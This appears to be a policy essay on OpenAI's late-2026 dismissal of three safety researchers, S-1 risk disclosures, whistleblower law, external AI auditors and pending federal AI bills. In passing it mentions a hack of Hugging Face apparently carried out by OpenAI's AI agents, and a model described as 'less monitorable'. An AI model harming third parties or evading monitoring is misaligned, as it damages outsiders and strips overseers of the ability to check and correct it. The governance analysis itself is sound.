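Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. They write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter.

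OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes OpenAI's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The three researchers gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other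 companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, traced the investigation to a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, had been set to disappear. The three deny leaking to the press or giving confidential information to outsiders.

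The disappearing messages help OpenAI's case, because a company may reasonably stop trusting staff who discuss its models with an outsider in messages it can't recover, even if it can't prove that a secret got out. But Wang's email access had nothing to do with Greenblatt. The researchers also say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak may have broken a rule that OpenAI hadn't written yet. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was punishing a leak, dissent or both. OpenAI could clear up part of this by publishing the rule it thinks each of them broke, without revealing any secrets.

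### What METR stood to lose

After the hack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access, which critics thought was too short and too limited. On September 12, Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

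Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, the firings could make the access less useful. An on-site evaluator still needs employees to explain which logs matter and which tests the company skipped. If those employees think a frank answer could get them fired, they will send the question to the legal department, and the evaluator would learn much less.

### How the firings affect people who stayed

The researchers' main fear was that former colleagues would keep quiet. Wang warned staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI disputed this. Nobody has published a survey or other measure of whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious, so the researchers' fear is reasonable but unconfirmed.

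The prediction is reasonable because a small change in risk can matter a lot to someone with valuable shares. Suppose an engineer will receive $2 million in stock only if she stays. If she thinks a candid message to METR carries a 1% chance of dismissal, its expected cost to her is $20,000. If the firings raise her estimate to 5%, that cost rises to $100,000, and she gains nothing personally by sending the message. The firings would have this effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, since she cannot tell what those reasons were.

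A clear rule would reduce that problem. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This is among the easiest to grant of the requests that departing staff made in 2026. However, a company that wanted its staff to avoid even permitted work with these organisations would have some reason to keep the rule vague.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, responded to the dismissals with a letter to Altman on October 29. They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by November 13. The questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI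 had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The letter also contains a good example of voice failing. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. To act on the warning, they would have had to accept a delay they could foresee in order to reduce the risk of a hack that might never happen.

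This is the clearest case in 2026 of officials acting because of what happened to particular employees. As soon as he read about the firings, Casar had promised to demand transparency. But individual members of Congress can't compel OpenAI to answer, and the officials who could were already investigating it for other reasons. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both became public by October 1, too early for the dispute over the firings to have prompted them.

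### Shares and the price of leaving

Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO in June. Its S-1 was public by late October, and it amended the filing on November 10. OpenAI's third-quarter results reached the public only through leaks, which suggests that it has not yet published an S-1.

An approaching IPO makes dissent more expensive for employees whose shares have yet to "vest", or become theirs to keep. A researcher with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $3 million if she leaves after one year. If the offering doubles the share price, she gives up $6 million. She loses the same amount if she is fired, so the shares discourage speaking out as well as leaving.

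US securities law restricts what a company may say to promote its shares before a sale, so its lawyers will normally tell staff to avoid public comment. The pressure to stay quiet continues after the offering. Employees usually have to wait several months before they can sell, under a lock-up agreement, and until then a public warning that lowers the price also lowers their own wealth and their colleagues'. Once the lock-up ends, someone who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to quit, and a fall in the price no longer hurts her much. If that happens at Anthropic and OpenAI, there may be more resignations in the year after each IPO than in the year before, though some people will leave because they no longer need the salary rather than in protest.

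A critic can do the most damage to a company in the weeks before its IPO, because investors are deciding what to pay. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. At that valuation, a warning that lowered the price by 1% would take $3.8 billion off the value of all its shares. The company itself would raise $190 million less if it sold 5% of its shares in the offering. No published evidence shows that any resignation in 2026 moved the price of an AI company by even 1%.

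### What an S-1 makes a company answer for

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who called this "not an ordinary technology risk". The filing also lists the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

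Coxon had complained in September that executives privately expressed fears they toned down for the press. Six weeks later his former employer, Anthropic, was warning investors about human extinction. No published evidence connects the two, and securities law is enough to explain the warning. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which consists mainly of the S-1, contained a false statement about something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to include the worst case whether or not anyone resigned.

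The law also limits how much such a warning can change, because it makes Anthropic answerable to shareholders for what it tells them but not to the public for the danger. A company that warns investors of a catastrophe also protects itself, since they will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. Disclosing 93 pages of risks can therefore reduce the company's legal exposure from taking them.

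Warning investors about a long list of risks protects a company less if one of them has already happened. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook had told investors that misuse of data *could* harm its business. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that shareholders could sue because, by their account, Facebook knew that the misuse had already occurred. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without a decision, which left the ruling in place.

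Insiders have information that matters under this rule. If OpenAI wrote in an S-1 that its monitoring of models "may" prove inadequate, the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring before the hack could be important witnesses. An employee's internal safety complaint is harder to ignore when it may later be evidence of what the company knew when it sold its shares.

The same reasoning could give the ads principles more legal force. If OpenAI repeated in an S-1 that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and this was untrue, shareholders could sue, giving outsiders a way to penalize OpenAI. This would work best for specific promises, such as never selling users' data to advertisers, because courts tend to dismiss vague claims, such as putting trust above revenue, as ordinary corporate optimism. Securities law also would not punish the open, gradual loosening that Hitzig predicted,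 because OpenAI could disclose each change, and shareholders would have no complaint if it made them money.

Anthropic's November amendment to its S-1 is a small example of what an outsider with access may be able to do. On November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and separately wrote that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic told investors in the amendment that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR caused the disclosure, and Anthropic redacted most of the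 evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR could compare the company's public claims with its private data, which Hitzig and Coxon could not do in public after they left.

### Which insiders the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but much of what worries AI staff breaks no law. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, made this point. Its 13 signers wanted companies to let staff raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed.

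California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, offers partial protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with biological weapons or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give each person who makes one a monthly update on their response.

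The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, but it seems not to have left committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already protects employees of publicly traded companies, so an IPO would extend that protection to many more AI workers.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
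|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Staff responsible for the gravest safety risks | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues able to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors generally | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let someone steal the technology | Federal agencies, Congress, and managers |
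| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies | Suspected fraud on shareholders or a breach of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, and managers |

None of these laws protects someone who goes to a newspaper or a private research group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy organisation LawAI, made the same observation about California law after the October dismissals. He says in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knows of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He has a point, because a company could not keep secrets if any employee could lawfully pass them to a private group of their choice. But OpenAI had invited METR in, so it was not simply a group of Korbak's choice. The law has no category for an outsider who is auditing a company at the company's request.

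The three researchers might have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for what they said internally. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Balesni's concern would still have to be about a specific and substantial danger, and a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor may not be enough.

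Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have protected Hitzig. She resigned, so there was no retaliation for a court to undo. She took her argument to the New York Times, which is not a protected recipient under any version of these laws. She also made a forecast about the ad rules, and did not allege a breach of law or a specific danger. A law that covered a complaint like hers would probably also cover almost any disagreement about strategy. She could leave and criticise OpenAI without losing her shares mainly because the company had retreated on non-disparagement in 2024.

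Former employees had some part in creating these protections. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, publicly supported an earlier California bill that contained whistleblower protections. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 revived those protections. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of the outside groups that also worked on SB 53 accused OpenAI of intimidation. Grassley's interest also began with employees, who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. He then wrote to the company in August 2024, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). He introduced his bill nine months later. In each case the employees offered a document or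 a specific legal complaint.

### Auditors by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

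Oddly, the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are settled, and most have a commercial reason to choose a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same weakness, since the company pays the firm that checks its accounts, but the law requires the audit and a regulator can punish the auditor. These voluntary commitments have no such backing, and there is no publicly known penalty for breaking them.

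Auditors could still make it riskier for companies to ignore staff. An employee who knows that a test was inadequate could tell the auditor while still employed, and the auditor could check the claim against the company's records. This would be much more useful than a resignation letter whose author has to leave the evidence behind. It would work only if auditors can speak to staff in private and publish what they find. Companies would also have to not treat those conversations as leaks, which is why Korbak's dismissal matters.

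The September commitments have no known link to any departing employee. Coxon resigned three weeks before the companies signed them and four days before Altman promised evaluators better access, so his posts may have added to the pressure. But the summer's hacks are a more obvious cause. METR's report on Hugging Face came out in late August, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management had to take responsibility for what its agents had done. The commitments also do not appear to cover Hitzig's subject. She proposed a board with binding power over the data behind ads, not a safety auditor.

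### The bills before Congress

A law could create the missing penalty. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4, none of which has passed. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws such as California's.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so ignoring a safety problem could delay the product and its revenue. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest: it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

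Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would also work inside the companies, which could matter more to staff than the bill's other provisions. METR is a private organisation, so an employee who tells it too much has little legal protection. Telling a government evaluator about a catastrophic danger would probably count as reporting to a federal authority, which SB 53 already protects. It would then have been much harder to punish Korbak for the conversations that he says lost him his job.

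Liability would change the companies' incentives most directly. When OpenAI's executives told staff that tests had to move fast, the harm from a failed test would fall largely on others, including Hugging Face. If OpenAI had to pay for that harm, a warning from two employees would also alert it to a financial risk. Ignoring the warning would weaken OpenAI's position in court, because the victim's lawyers could show that the company knew about the danger.

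The known links between these bills and departing employees are weak. The clearest is an earlier letter to Altman in which Trahan and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts described how Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it, and had admitted this only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The letter shows that an insider's evidence reached Trahan before she sponsored her bill, but not that it shaped the bill. No comparable link is known for Schiff's bill. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities resembles a request in the July letter, but no known document connects the two.

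Lawmakers have also received evidence from people who still have access. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that cited warnings about Astra from safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for its Hugging Face investigation. The letter also quoted OpenAI's admission that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Sources like these make Congress less dependent on resignations to learn about problems.

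None of these bills will affect the companies' choices soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. Anthropic expects to complete its share offering long before then.
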